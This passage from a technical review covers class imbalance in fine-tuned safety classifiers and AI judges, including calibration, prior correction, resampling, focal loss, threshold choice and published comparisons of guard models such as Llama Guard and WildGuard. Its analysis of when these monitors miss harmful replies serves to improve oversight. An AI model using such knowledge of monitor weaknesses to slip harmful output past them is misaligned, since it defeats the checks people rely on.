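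The F1 measure in that test weights each label by its frequency, so always choosing a label that covered 90% of tweets would have scored 85. Always choosing a label that covered about 31% would have scored 15. If the models did always choose one label, that label did not cover an overwhelming majority of the tweets.

### Accurate probabilities, too few flags

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often items are positive, so that 20% of the items it scores at 0.20 are positive. A well-calibrated model can still have majority-class bias at a threshold of 0.5.

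Suppose a judge reads 10,000 replies, of which 360 are harmful. It is perfectly calibrated and has a *d*′ of 2, the same as Judge A in the earlier example. Before it reads a reply, the odds are 27 to 1 against harm, so the probability of harm exceeds 50% only if the evidence in the reply favours harm by more than 27 to 1. By the signal detection formulas, this judge would find only 94 of the 360 harmful replies and raise about 40 false alarms, a prediction bias of −63%.

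Yet the judge's 10,000 probabilities would add up to 360, the actual number of harmful replies. Many of those replies would have probabilities of 10%, 20% or 40%, which are all below the threshold.

A judge that answers "no problem" when a reply has a 30% chance of being harmful is working correctly, because that answer will be right 70% of the time. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that standard learning methods maximize accuracy and so implicitly use a threshold of 0.5. This threshold is wrong only because missing a harmful reply usually matters more than raising a false alarm.

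The threshold matters less when the judge is better at separating harmful replies from harmless ones. If fine-tuning raised the judge's *d*′ to 4, the judge would find 317 of the 360 harmful replies at the same threshold and wrongly flag 23 harmless ones, a prediction bias of only −6%. Fine-tuning on rare problems can therefore reduce misses, even though it teaches the model that problems are rare.

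### Few positives and inconsistent labels

Having few positive examples makes the bias toward the majority class worse. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) showed that logistic regression, a much simpler classifier than a language model, tends to underestimate the probability of rare events such as wars, even given their low base rate.

Their explanation also applies to harmful replies. A training set with 9,640 harmless replies covers nearly the full range of harmless text, including the kinds that look most like harm, but its handful of harmful replies probably includes none of the mildest kinds. The boundary that best divides the training examples will then be too close to the obvious harmful cases, and the model will miss mild ones.

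In the simplest case that King and Zeng analyse, with *n* items and a prevalence of *π*, the error in the log-odds is roughly

(*π* − 0.5) / [*nπ*(1 − *π*)]

When *π* is small, this is close to −1 divided by twice the number of positives, so it depends mainly on how many positives there are, not how rare they are. Allison (2012) explains in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* that 20 events in a sample of 1,000 are a problem, while 2,000 in 100,000 are ample, although both are 2%.

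For 20 positives in 1,000, the formula gives an error of −0.025, which lowers the odds by about 2.5%. But the formula is for a classifier with one input variable and one adjustable number. A language model adjusts millions of weights or more, so it can memorise 20 examples without learning what they have in common. The formula doesn't measure the effect of this.

Fine-tuning on too few positives can harm a model's ability to separate positives from negatives, as well as its calibration. *Large Language Models are Good Relational Learners* (2025) fine-tuned language models to make predictions from database records, including tasks where only 3% to 5% of the training items were positive. It reports that models trained on such imbalanced data usually reach very high accuracy but a low area under the ROC curve, which lowering the threshold wouldn't fix.

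Inconsistent labels add to the problem. The counts that Mishra and colleagues report for their two human annotators imply that both marked 93 pairs as harmful and only one of them marked another 78. Suppose that each annotator had labelled half of a training set. A reply that only one of them considered harmful would have a 50% chance of being labelled harmful, and a perfect model would predict that probability. Any further doubt would push the predicted probability below the threshold.

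Random labelling errors also corrupt the rarer label more. If annotators mislabel 2% of each group, among 1,000 replies they will miss about one of the 36 harmful ones and wrongly mark about 19 harmless ones as harmful. More than a third of the replies labelled "harmful" would be harmless.

### Correcting for a change in prevalence

Developers often change the mix of labels before training. If they repeat the harmful examples, for instance, the model learns that harm is more frequent than it is in real traffic. It then assigns probabilities of harm that are too high, which a simple formula corrects.

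Let *π*ₜ be the prevalence in the training data and *π*ᵤ the prevalence in use. Let *E* be the strength of the evidence in an item, meaning how many times likelier its text is among positive cases than among negative ones. The odds that an item is positive are the prior odds multiplied by *E*, so

*p*ₜ / (1 − *p*ₜ) = *E* × *π*ₜ / (1 − *π*ₜ)

*p*ᵤ / (1 − *p*ᵤ) = *E* × *π*ᵤ / (1 − *π*ᵤ)

Dividing one equation by the other removes *E*. Taking logarithms then gives

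log-odds(*p*ᵤ) = log-odds(*p*ₜ) − [log-odds(*π*ₜ) − log-odds(*π*ᵤ)]

Every score shifts by the same amount, the difference between the log-odds of the two prevalences, so the ranking of the scores stays the same. King and Zeng call this adjustment prior correction, and Elkan proves an equivalent formula.

Mishra and colleagues resampled their training data from about 3.6% harmful to 20%. This raised the prior odds of harm from 0.036 / 0.964, or 0.037, to 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25, which is a factor of 6.7, or 1.9 in log-odds. A score of 0.5 after resampling means even odds of harm. Corrected for the original rate, the odds are 1 / 6.7, or 0.15, and the probability is 0.13. To flag only replies that are more likely harmful than not, the developer would have to raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.87.

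The next table applies the formula to the judge with a *d*′ of 2. The judge classifies the same 10,000 replies at a threshold of 0.5 each time, and only the mix of labels in its training data changes.

| Share harmful in training | True chance of harm at a score of 0.5 | Found | Missed | False alarms | Prediction bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 50% | 94 | 266 | 40 | −63% |
| 20% | 13% | 223 | 137 | 436 | +83% |
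| 50% | 3.6% | 303 | 57 | 1,530 | +409% |

Changing the training mix turns a judge that flags far too few replies into one that flags far too many, but doesn't change how well it tells harmful replies from harmless ones. Moving the decision threshold would give the same results.

The correction matters even more when real problems are very rare. If a model trained on 20% positives is used where only 0.05% of items are positive, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a true probability of about 17%.

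#### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that positive and negative cases each look the same in training as in use, and that only their proportions differ. King and Zeng warn against breaking this assumption by accident. If researchers compare liver cancer patients from a hospital with a random sample of the public, the patients will also differ in how readily they seek medical care. A safety team could make the same mistake by taking its positive cases from user complaints and its negative cases from ordinary traffic, and the classifier might then learn to recognise complaints rather than safety problems.

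Synthetic examples can break the assumption too. Steigerwald and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write extra tweets for the rare labels, which raised the share of defamatory tweets in one training set from 12.7% to 25.4%. If the invented tweets resembled real ones, a score of 0.5 would correspond to a true probability of 0.30. But the researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure how diverse the invented tweets were and that the tweets may carry GPT-5.4's quirks.

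Even genuine examples may be too few to represent their group. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) makes this objection to prior correction in image recognition, where rare categories often vary more in the test images than the few training examples suggest, and shifting the scores can't make up for the missing variety.

A developer may also not know the prevalence in use. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) describes a way to estimate it without retraining or new labels. The developer starts with the training prevalence and averages the classifier's probabilities over the new items to get a new estimate. The developer then corrects the probabilities using that estimate, averages them again, and repeats until the estimate settles. The result depends heavily on good calibration, because when nearly all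 items are harmless, small errors in their probabilities can add up to more than the few real cases contribute.

### Weighting the loss

Class weighting multiplies the loss on rare labels so that each mistake on them has more effect. *Learning under Localized Minority Imbalance* (2026) gives the standard version, in which each label's weight is the total number of items divided by twice the number with that label. In a training set with 360 harmful and 9,640 harmless replies, the weights are 13.9 and 0.52, so each harmful reply has 27 times the weight of a harmless one. A model with no useful evidence then learns to give every reply a 50% probability of being harmful, as it would on a balanced training set. Prior correction can undo the effect of the weighting by treating *π*ₜ as 50%.

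Class-balanced loss uses milder weights. It assumes that new examples of a common label increasingly repeat what earlier ones taught, and replaces the number of examples, *n*, with an "effective number":

(1 − *β*ⁿ) / (1 − *β*)

The developer chooses *β*, a number just below 1. In the same training set, harmful replies would get 3.3 times the weight of harmless ones if *β* were 0.999, and 17 times if *β* were 0.9999.

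Loss weights mainly change how readily the model flags items, but they can also affect which features it learns first. Their influence may fade as training continues. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues explain that a solution with zero training loss stays optimal whatever the weights, because zero loss multiplied by any weight is still zero (*Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, 2020). A large language model can come close to fitting a few thousand items perfectly. Its scores may then shift less than the weights imply, so a developer who applies the full prior correction could overcorrect.

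Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 with a weighted loss on prompts and replies, then tested it on prompts alone with the same threshold. It flagged almost every pair. The researchers suggest that the model relied on replies because its developer had built it to read them. Weighting may also have contributed by teaching the model to treat harm as a likely answer when it lacked evidence.

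### Repeating or removing examples

Oversampling repeats the rare examples. To raise their share from 3.6% to 20%, a developer would include each harmful reply about 6.7 times, which has the same average effect on the loss as giving it 6.7 times the weight. The main danger is that the model memorises the repeated replies instead of learning what makes them harmful.

*A Tale of Two Classes* (2025) found that oversampling and undersampling both did worse than a weighted loss when the rarer label covered only 1% of the training images. It attributes oversampling's weaker result to repeating the rare images so often that the model overfitted to them.

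*HealthSLM-Bench* (2025) tried oversampling with small language models that predict health from wearable-device data. Most did worse, and Qwen2-1.5B's accuracy at predicting fatigue fell from 63.2% to 0.7%. The paper attributes this to noise in the rare labels, which repetition amplifies. Some loss of accuracy is normal when a model starts to use rare labels more often, but that alone can't explain a fall to 0.7%. The model may have started predicting one very rare label for almost every item. The researchers also grouped the training items so that each update used only one label, which could itself make a model unstable.

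Undersampling removes common examples instead. To make harmful replies 20% of the training set, it discards 8,200 of the 9,640 harmless ones. Training then takes less compute and doesn't repeat examples, but the model sees fewer of the harmless replies that resemble harmful ones, such as news reports, fiction and refusals. It may then raise more false alarms in use, which prior correction can't fully fix.

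King and Zeng advise that, where collecting data is costly, it is seldom worth gathering more than about two to five times as many negative cases as positive ones. A 20% share of positives falls within that range, but their advice concerns models with a few well-chosen variables. A language model has to learn the relevant features from the text, so it probably benefits more from extra harmless examples.

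Steigerwald and colleagues tested an extreme version of undersampling. They trained some models without any examples of the majority label, so these models could only choose between kinds of harm. They then combined these models' votes with those of models trained on all the labels. When a small model was used as the harm-only model, the combined system flagged too much in the task about attitudes to democracy.

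Finding more real positives avoids the drawbacks of both methods. The *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes judges that Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform, fine-tuned on human ratings of its recommendation system. The ratings were severely imbalanced, and the trained judges showed what the report calls "Majority Class Bias". The developers added rare examples from earlier rounds of annotation and removed some of the common ones, favouring recent examples. They report better accuracy on the rare labels. The extra examples contained new information, so they could improve separation. But the developers changed both groups at once, so their result doesn't show how much each change helped.

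### Focal loss

Focal loss reduces the influence of items that the model already gets right:

loss = −*α*(1 − *q*)^*γ* ln *q*

Here *q* is the probability the model gives to the correct label, *α* is an optional weight for each label, and *γ* controls how strongly the loss discounts easy items. With *γ* at 2, the loss on a harmless reply that the model rates 96% likely to be harmless falls to 0.16% of its usual value, while the loss on a harmful reply that the model rates 10% likely to be harmful falls only to 81%. Training therefore concentrates on difficult items, which may change the features the model learns.

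Without label weights, focal loss doesn't change the point at which an ideal model switches its answer, although people often describe it as a remedy for majority-class bias. For an item with a true 50% chance of being harmful, the loss is smallest at a score of 0.5, just as with cross-entropy. For other items, focal loss pulls the scores towards 0.5. With *γ* at 2, the loss for an item with a 3.6% chance of harm is smallest at a score of about 0.23. The scores are therefore no longer calibrated probabilities, and a developer must recalibrate them before applying prior correction.

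*Ustnlp16 at SemEval-2025 Task 9* (2025), an entry in a competition on classifying food hazards, used focal loss with the same weight for every label (*α* = 1). Any increase in how often the model predicted rare labels would therefore have had to come from a change in what it learned. Steigerwald and colleagues combined focal loss with inverse-frequency weights, which directly favour rare labels.

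Focal loss can also give too much influence to mislabelled items. If an annotator marks a harmless reply as harmful, a good model will keep assigning that label a low probability, so focal loss will keep giving the reply a high weight.

### Building the base rate into the loss

For a classifier with two labels, Menon and colleagues propose adding the log-odds of the base rate, ln[*π* / (1 − *π*)], to the model's score *z* during training and removing it afterwards. A model that gives every item a *z* of 0 then already predicts the correct base rate, so training does not have to shift *z* to match it. In use, the developer flags any item whose *z* is above 0, meaning that its text is more likely among positive cases than among negative ones.

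Developers can also make the same adjustment after ordinary training by subtracting the base rate's log-odds from each score. For simple models the two approaches give the same answer, but a neural network may learn different features when the adjustment is part of training. Menon and colleagues recommend checking calibration before adjusting a trained model, because neural networks' probabilities are often inaccurate.

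The adjustment is meant to maximize balanced accuracy, which may not be what a developer wants. With it, the judge with a *d*′ of 2 finds 303 harmful replies and raises 1,530 false alarms (the last row of the earlier table).

Combining corrections for class imbalance can overcorrect. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested this on images with 100 labels. Balanced sampling alone gave 18.2% accuracy on the rarest labels and 64.3% on the most common. Adding logit adjustment raised accuracy on the rarest labels to 31.4% but lowered it to 48.7% on the most common, and overall accuracy fell slightly. In a safety classifier, resampling the rare class from 3.6% to 20% of the training data and then weighting classes inversely to their original frequencies would multiply the predicted odds of the rare class by about 180. A score of 0.5 would then correspond to a true probability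 of about 0.6%.

### Moving the threshold instead

The simplest approach is to train on the natural mix of examples and lower the threshold. This doesn't harm calibration, discard data or repeat examples. Elkan recommends it, arguing that rebalancing has little effect on what two older kinds of classifier learn beyond the base rate. Neural networks may behave differently, because the mix of examples affects every step of their training. Lowering the threshold also doesn't help if the model gives all items nearly the same score.

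A fair test of any other method should therefore compare it with ordinary fine-tuning at a well-chosen threshold. Provost (2001), in *Provost on dealing with the case when one class is rare*, criticized researchers for changing the mix of labels without recalculating the threshold, which called their results into question. If a resampled model finds more problems than an ordinary one when both use a threshold of 0.5, the whole gain may come from flagging more cases overall.

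Mishra and colleagues compared six options for each of their five classifiers: ordinary cross-entropy, a weighted loss, oversampling, undersampling, weighted oversampling and focal loss. They chose the option with the highest sensitivity on the validation data, using F1 to decide between options within two percentage points of each other. They chose oversampling for two classifiers, and a weighted loss, focal loss and ordinary cross-entropy for one each.

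These choices don't establish that any method is best. The validation data contained only about 190 harmful pairs, so chance could shift a classifier's sensitivity by about three points. The paper doesn't specify whether the options were compared at a threshold of 0.5 or after tuning the threshold for each one. It says that plain fine-tuning does not work well with such imbalance, yet its own rule selected plain fine-tuning for one of the five classifiers.

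## Fine-tuned classifiers compared with zero-shot ones

Fine-tuning usually improves a classifier on data like its training data, often by a wide margin, but it doesn't always reduce missed cases. When a classifier initially flags too much, fine-tuning mainly reduces false alarms and sometimes causes new misses. The gains can also shrink or disappear on data from other sources.

### Five safety classifiers before and after training

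Mishra and colleagues tested five ready-made classifiers on 6,998 pairs of prompt and reply, then fine-tuned them and tested them again. Prompt-Guard-2 and ProtectAI's DeBERTa model are small models built to detect prompt injection, which is text meant to override a chatbot's instructions. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard are larger guard models that can classify replies as well as prompts. The fifth, LAYA, is a small decision model. The training data contained about 1,100 harmful pairs, and the test data contained about 249 (3.56% of the test pairs).

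The published precision and sensitivity are enough to calculate approximate counts. The last column gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which measures how well a classifier's scores rank harmful pairs above the others across all thresholds. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one about 0.036 here.

| | Harmful pairs found (of 249) | False alarms | Prediction bias | AUPRC |
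|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 153 → 188 | 1,710 → 104 | +650% → +17% | 0.076 → 0.683 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 106 → 187 | 121 → 118 | −9% → +23% | 0.357 → 0.646 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 111 → 218 | 527 → 73 | +156% → +17% | 0.252 → 0.885 |
| WildGuard | 183 → 189 | 182 → 139 | +47% → +32% | 0.615 → 0.685 |
| LAYA | 134 → 178 | 2,060 → 117 | +780% → +19% | 0.099 → 0.706 |

Llama Guard improved most, with sensitivity rising from 44.6% to 87.6% and precision from 17.4% to 74.9%. Before fine-tuning, it flagged more than twice as many pairs as were harmful and still missed over half of the harmful ones, so its problem was poorly distinguishing harmful pairs from harmless ones rather than majority-class bias.

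The untrained Llama Guard also seems to have based its flags more on the request than on the reply. Without the replies, it flagged about 3,500 pairs, half of the test set, and about half of the prompts are labeled "malicious". With the replies, it flagged only about 638 pairs, but it also found fewer of the harmful ones, 111 instead of 182.

All five classifiers found more harmful pairs after training, but the largest change was in false alarms, which fell by 94% for both DeBERTa and LAYA, even though the researchers had picked each classifier's method of handling imbalance for its sensitivity. The exception was Prompt-Guard-2, which improved almost entirely by finding more harmful pairs. It was the only classifier that flagged slightly too few pairs before training.

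### Better separation or a better threshold

The fine-tuned classifiers had an advantage unrelated to what they learned. Mishra and colleagues chose each one's threshold to maximise F1 on validation data, while the zero-shot classifiers apparently kept their default settings.

A better threshold can't explain Llama Guard's improvement, though. A classifier that finds 218 harmful pairs with 73 false alarms must have an AUPRC of at least 0.47, even if all 73 false alarms scored higher than every harmful pair. The untrained model's AUPRC was 0.252, so it could not have matched that result at any threshold. It would have raised about 3,000 false alarms to find as many harmful pairs, according to the signal detection formula.

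The same calculation rules out a threshold explanation for DeBERTa and LAYA, but not for Prompt-Guard-2 or WildGuard. WildGuard's AUPRC rose only slightly, and some of that rise could be due to chance. Seven models answered each prompt and the harmful replies cluster by prompt, so the test set has fewer independent positives than its 249 harmful replies. In the full collection, 1,535 harmful replies came from 509 prompts, so the 249 probably came from about 85.

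After fine-tuning, Llama Guard performed much better than WildGuard, a model of similar size that had been far better before training. The reason is unclear. Llama Guard was trained with a weighted loss and WildGuard with oversampling, and only one result is reported for each, so the gap could come from the method, the model or an unlucky training run.

All five fine-tuned classifiers flagged more pairs than were harmful, by 17% to 32%. Choosing the threshold by F1 encourages this, because F1 is highest when a classifier flags every item whose true chance of being positive exceeds half its best achievable F1. For Llama Guard, with an F1 of 0.807, that cutoff is about 40%. The paper gives no results at a threshold of 0.5, so it doesn't show whether these classifiers would have had majority-class bias without threshold tuning.

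### Whose labels the classifiers learned

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labelled all the pairs, so the fine-tuned classifiers were both trained and tested on its labels. The zero-shot classifiers had learned other definitions of harm. Some of the improvement from fine-tuning therefore comes from imitating Gemini, including any mistakes it makes consistently.

The audit of 1,050 pairs shows roughly how much this matters. The agreement rates that Mishra and colleagues report imply the following overlaps with Gemini's 163 harmful labels.

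| | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs the annotator marked as harmful | 161 | 103 |
| Also marked by Gemini | 138 | 94 |
| Marked only by the annotator | 23 | 9 |
| Marked only by Gemini | 25 | 69 |

If the second, stricter annotator is right, 42% of Gemini's harmful labels in this sample are wrong. A classifier that copied Gemini perfectly would have a reported precision of 100%, but its precision by that annotator's standard would be 58%. Kappa was 0.83 between Gemini and the first annotator, 0.67 between Gemini and the second, and 0.66 between the two annotators. Gemini agreed with the first annotator more than the annotators agreed with each other. This makes it a reasonable labeller, but the annotators' disagreement leaves the definition of harm unsettled.

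Gemini is also the only general-purpose judge in the study. It found 86% of the pairs in the audit sample that the first annotator considered harmful, with a precision of 85%. The study therefore shows that training improves guard models that had learned other definitions, but not that a fine-tuned guard model beats a good general judge, since Gemini supplied the answers.

The test pairs also closely resembled the training pairs because they came from the same four prompt collections and seven models. The fine-tuned classifiers other than Llama Guard did fairly well even without seeing the reply, with an AUPRC of 0.38 to 0.51, compared with 0.04 to 0.30 before training. Since a prompt doesn't show what the reply says, these classifiers must have learned which kinds of request tend to get harmful replies from these models. That knowledge may not help much with a chatbot that refuses different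 requests.

### Broken guidelines in customer service

Yang and colleagues' tests on contact-centre conversations are closer to the comparison most developers care about, because they start from general models. For each turn, a judge had to identify the guideline that applied and whether the agent had broken it. In each cell, the first figure is the share of compliant turns the judge got right, and the second is the share of violations it detected.

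| | Healthcare | Insurance | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% / 57% | 83% / 55% | 84% / 51% |
| GPT-5 | 93% / 78% | 92% / 84% | 92% / 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92% / 95% | 92% / 95% | 88% / 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, zero-shot | 49% / 26% | 49% / 32% | 44% / 28% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 87% / 89% | 89% / 87% | 89% / 89% |

Fine-tuning on 1,400 airline examples roughly tripled the share of violations that Qwen3-8B detected, and the gain carried over to healthcare and insurance. After fine-tuning, the small model detected more violations than GPT-5 in all three areas but did slightly worse on compliant turns. Gemini 3 Pro detected more violations than either model without training on the task.

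The first figure understates specificity, because a judge had to name the right guideline as well as recognise that the turn was compliant. Yang and colleagues reviewed 208 of GPT-5's errors on compliant turns and attributed 57% of them to choosing the wrong guideline. In their example of this error, GPT-5 correctly said there was no violation.

Even so, the scores limit how many turns each judge could have flagged. An average healthcare conversation has 4.2 violations and 12.5 compliant turns. GPT-4o would miss 1.8 violations and wrongly flag at most 1.2 compliant turns, so it flagged too few turns overall. The fine-tuned judge would miss 0.5 violations but might wrongly flag as many as 1.6 compliant turns. Fine-tuning may therefore have taken this judge from missing most violations to flagging too many turns.

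The test's construction also favoured the fine-tuned judge. The researchers created violations and kept only those that a model judge missed. This lowers the scores of zero-shot judges, especially any that tend to miss the same violations as the judge used for filtering. The fine-tuned judge, by contrast, was trained on examples produced by the same process. GPT-5 was given the correct answers before it wrote the reasoning in those examples, which helps explain how a much smaller model trained on them could outperform GPT-5.

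If violations were about as common in the training conversations as in the airline test set (a quarter of turns), the fine-tuned judge also learned a base rate that suited the test set. It would then probably flag too many turns in a real contact centre where violations are much rarer.

### Hate speech: fewer false alarms and more misses

Fine-tuning a general model can also make it miss more cases, as happened in an experiment with GPT-4o-mini. In *Improving hate speech detection with large language models*, Umansky, Kubli and colleagues (2026) used 494 German-language comments from the websites of two Swiss newspapers. Three experts labelled 238 (48%) as hateful or toxic, so such comments were not rare in the sample. Five other groups of people labelled the same comments, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each group's labels.

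The table compares the zero-shot model with the versions trained on 250 comments, all using the same prompt. As before, *d*′ measures separation.

| Source of training labels | Harmful comments found (of 238) | False alarms (of 256) | Prediction bias | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 230 | 144 | +57% | 1.7 |
| Research assistants | 199 | 40 | 0% | 2.0 |
| Prolific crowd workers | 173 | 38 | −11% | 1.6 |
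| Citizen scientists | 187 | 63 | +5% | 1.5 |
| Activists | 133 | 18 | −37% | 1.6 |
| Appen crowd workers | 153 | 60 | −11% | 1.1 |

The zero-shot row differs from the one in the supplement's table for this two-way task, which lists 94 harmful comments found and 19 false alarms. The supplement's row counts the answer "toxic speech" as harmless, while the rows for the fine-tuned models count it as harmful. Umansky and colleagues also give more detailed results for three labels, which can be used to count every row the same way. In the published table, training on the research assistants' labels appears to raise sensitivity from 39% to 84%, but with consistent counting it lowers sensitivity from 97% to 84%.

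False alarms fell from 144 to 40, but misses rose from 8 to 39. The main paper nevertheless attributes the improvement to fewer false alarms without a corresponding rise in misses. The tradeoff may still be good for a newspaper that doesn't want to delete legitimate comments, but it could be bad for a service looking for suicidal users.

Most of the fine-tuned versions were no better than the zero-shot model at telling harmful comments from harmless ones. Training on labels from the activists or the Prolific workers left *d*′ almost unchanged and mainly raised the model's threshold for flagging a comment. The activists had labelled cautiously, with the highest precision and lowest sensitivity of the five groups, and the model trained on their labels flagged 37% too few comments. Training on labels from the Appen workers, who agreed with one another little more than chance would predict, made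 the model worse at telling harmful comments from harmless ones.

Only fine-tuning on the research assistants' labels improved *d*′, and that gain is doubtful. The results cover all 494 comments, so they seem to include the 250 used in training. A model that had memorised the research assistants' labels, which were close to the experts', would do well on those comments. With only 100 training comments, *d*′ was 1.7, the same as with no training. The test is also so small that chance could explain a difference of 0.3.

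Changing the prompt had a similar effect to some of the training. With the instructions given to the human annotators, the zero-shot model found 226 harmful comments and raised 106 false alarms. Adding a short United Nations definition of hate speech reduced the harmful comments found to 180 and the false alarms to 62. A developer who only wants fewer false alarms may therefore not need to fine-tune.

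### Rare labels in German tweets

Harmful tweets were much rarer in the data that Steigerwald and colleagues used. Fine-tuning beat prompting for all five of their models on all four tasks. For their largest model, with 128 billion parameters, fine-tuning raised the average F1 of the two labels from 79 to 87 on detecting calls to action. On classifying attitudes to the democratic order, it raised the model's score from 35 to 71.

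The paper includes no confusion matrices, but one score is low enough to show the direction of error. Before fine-tuning, the base version of LLäMmlein, a German language model, scored 34 on calls to action. A program that always answered "no" would have scored 48, because 91% of the tweets contained no call to action. To score as low as 34, LLäMmlein must have wrongly flagged at least 43% of those tweets. Fine-tuning raised its score to 86, so the gain must have come largely from removing false alarms.

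The prompted models may have been at a disadvantage. The researchers chose each model's prompt with an automatic search that scored candidates on samples with equal numbers of each label. A prompt that makes a model flag too many tweets can do well on a balanced sample but badly when only 9% of tweets are positive. Searching on samples with the natural mix of labels might have narrowed the gap, though probably not on the harder tasks.

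### Performance on new datasets

A fine-tuned classifier learns a definition and a base rate that may both be wrong for other data. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, measured the resulting loss in performance. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small general model, on 36 English datasets about hate speech and related abuse. They then trained nine more versions, each without the training data from one of the nine test datasets.

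Across 17 tasks, the zero-shot model scored an average of 50.4, with most tasks measured by F1. Fine-tuning on every dataset except the tested one raised the average to 56.4, with higher scores on 11 tasks and lower scores on 6. Including the tested dataset raised the average to 70.3, so about 70% of the total gain came from training on examples from that dataset.

Three of those six tasks are to decide whether an abusive text is aimed at someone. The answer was "yes" for 51% of the training items in one dataset and for 85% and 88% in the other two. Edman and colleagues suggest that differences in guidelines or collection methods may explain this. For example, only attacks on individuals count in the first dataset, while at least one of the others includes attacks on groups.

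On the dataset with 85% "yes" labels, the zero-shot model scored 63.4 and the version trained on other datasets scored 44.0. If the test items had the same mix, always answering "yes" would score about 46, so the trained model may have labeled nearly every text "yes". Adding the dataset's own training examples raised the score only to 52.8, still well below the zero-shot score. This looks like majority-class bias caused by fine-tuning, although F1 scores alone can't confirm it.

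The version trained on all the English data also did worse than the zero-shot model in other languages. On HateCheck, a set of short test cases, it classified almost all non-hateful text correctly in every language but missed much of the hateful text, especially in Arabic and Hindi. It was defaulting to the non-hateful label, even though most HateCheck cases are hateful. Edman and colleagues suggest that the model had seen more harmless text in these languages during its original training.

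Training on data in the target language appears to avoid much of this problem. *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* (2025) compared, in eight non-English languages, prompted models with fine-tuned encoders (smaller models that classify text instead of writing it). The fine-tuned encoders did better on most of the datasets of real posts.

Training a model on a different judging task does little to prevent either missed violations or false alarms. Yang and colleagues also tested nine reward models, most of them trained to score replies by how much people would like them. These models did not have to name the guideline, so their scores on compliant turns are true specificities. In healthcare, URM-LLaMa passed 95% of compliant turns but found only 35% of violations. Another model, from the InternLM2 family, found 96% of violations but passed only 14% of compliant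 turns.

Another approach is to train only the final decision step. In *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026), a general model answers ten yes/no questions about a text, such as whether it targets a protected group, contains a slur or merely quotes someone else. A small decision tree, trained on human labels, then classifies the text from those answers. This method was less accurate than full fine-tuning on familiar data, but its performance dropped less on other datasets, where it outperformed the fine-tuned models in several cases. The tree is also easy to retrain when new annotators apply a different standard.

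### How the starting errors shape the result

The direction of a classifier's errors before training goes a long way towards predicting which errors fall.

| Before fine-tuning | Examples | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Flags too much and misses many | Llama Guard 3, DeBERTa, LAYA | Far fewer false alarms and fewer misses |
| Flags too much and misses few | GPT-4o-mini on hate speech | Fewer false alarms but more misses |
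| Flags slightly too little and misses many | Prompt-Guard-2 | Fewer misses, with false alarms unchanged |
| Separates fairly well already | WildGuard | Small gains on both |

This is consistent with training moving a model's flagging rate towards the base rate, so that a model that flags far too much flags less. Whether it also misses more problems depends on how much better it separates them from safe cases. Llama Guard's *d*′, which measures this separation, rose from about 1.3 to 3.5, enough to reduce both false alarms and misses. GPT-4o-mini's *d*′ barely rose, so nearly every change reduced one type of error but increased the other.

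The evidence for this pattern comes from only a few models, and each study chose its thresholds and labels differently. Fine-tuning can also bias a model towards the common label, as happened with the judges that Taobao trained on its imbalanced ratings.

For rare safety problems, the most important case is a general model that flags too few cases of the problem and is then fine-tuned on labels in their natural proportions. None of these comparisons gives confusion matrices for such a model before and after fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B comes closest, since it missed about three-quarters of the healthcare violations before training. But violations weren't rare, appearing in about a quarter of the turns, and the model's score of 49% on compliant turns doesn't show whether it flagged too few turns or too many.

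## Choosing how many false alarms to accept

A lower threshold finds more problems but raises more false alarms, so the most sensitive setting isn't always the best one.

### Precision when problems are rare

Let *s* be the sensitivity, *f* the false positive rate (the share of harmless items that the classifier flags) and *π* the prevalence. True positives make up a share *sπ* of all items and false alarms a share *f*(1 − *π*), so

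precision = *sπ* / [*sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)]

Suppose 0.1% of conversations contain a problem, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. Among 100,000 conversations, it finds 80 of the 100 problems and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless conversations. Only 80 of its 1,079 flags are correct, so its precision is 7.4%.

Higher sensitivity alone would hardly improve precision. If the classifier found all 100 problems with the same number of false alarms, its precision would be 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% instead, with sensitivity unchanged, would raise precision to 44%.

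### Weighing the two errors

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If an item has a probability *p* of being a problem, leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of *p* × (cost of a miss). Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm). Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

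The threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%, if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and 50% if the two are equally bad.

The table uses the signal detection formulas to compare three thresholds for the example classifier. The total cost counts each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 20.

| Probability at the threshold | Problems found (of 100) | False alarms | Precision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
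| 4.8% | 64 | 241 | 21% | 961 |
| 1.0% | 80 | 999 | 7.4% | 1,399 |
| 0.08% | 95 | 6,380 | 1.5% | 6,480 |

Moving from the second row to the third finds 15 more problems but adds about 360 false alarms for each. At these costs, a classifier with 95% sensitivity is worse than flagging nothing, which would cost 2,000.

The threshold in the second row is also too loose, even though its precision of 7.4% is above 4.8%. Precision is an average over all flagged conversations, including the obvious cases. The conversations just above the threshold have only a 1% chance of containing a problem, so flagging them does more harm than good.

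The cost rule needs calibrated probabilities, which judges rarely provide. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a paper on using judges to train other models, describes the probabilities read from judges' output tokens as badly overconfident. A classifier trained on resampled data also needs prior correction before the rule is applied. A developer can avoid the need for calibration by trying many thresholds on labelled items from live traffic and picking the one with the lowest total cost.

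### Blocking, reviewing and counting

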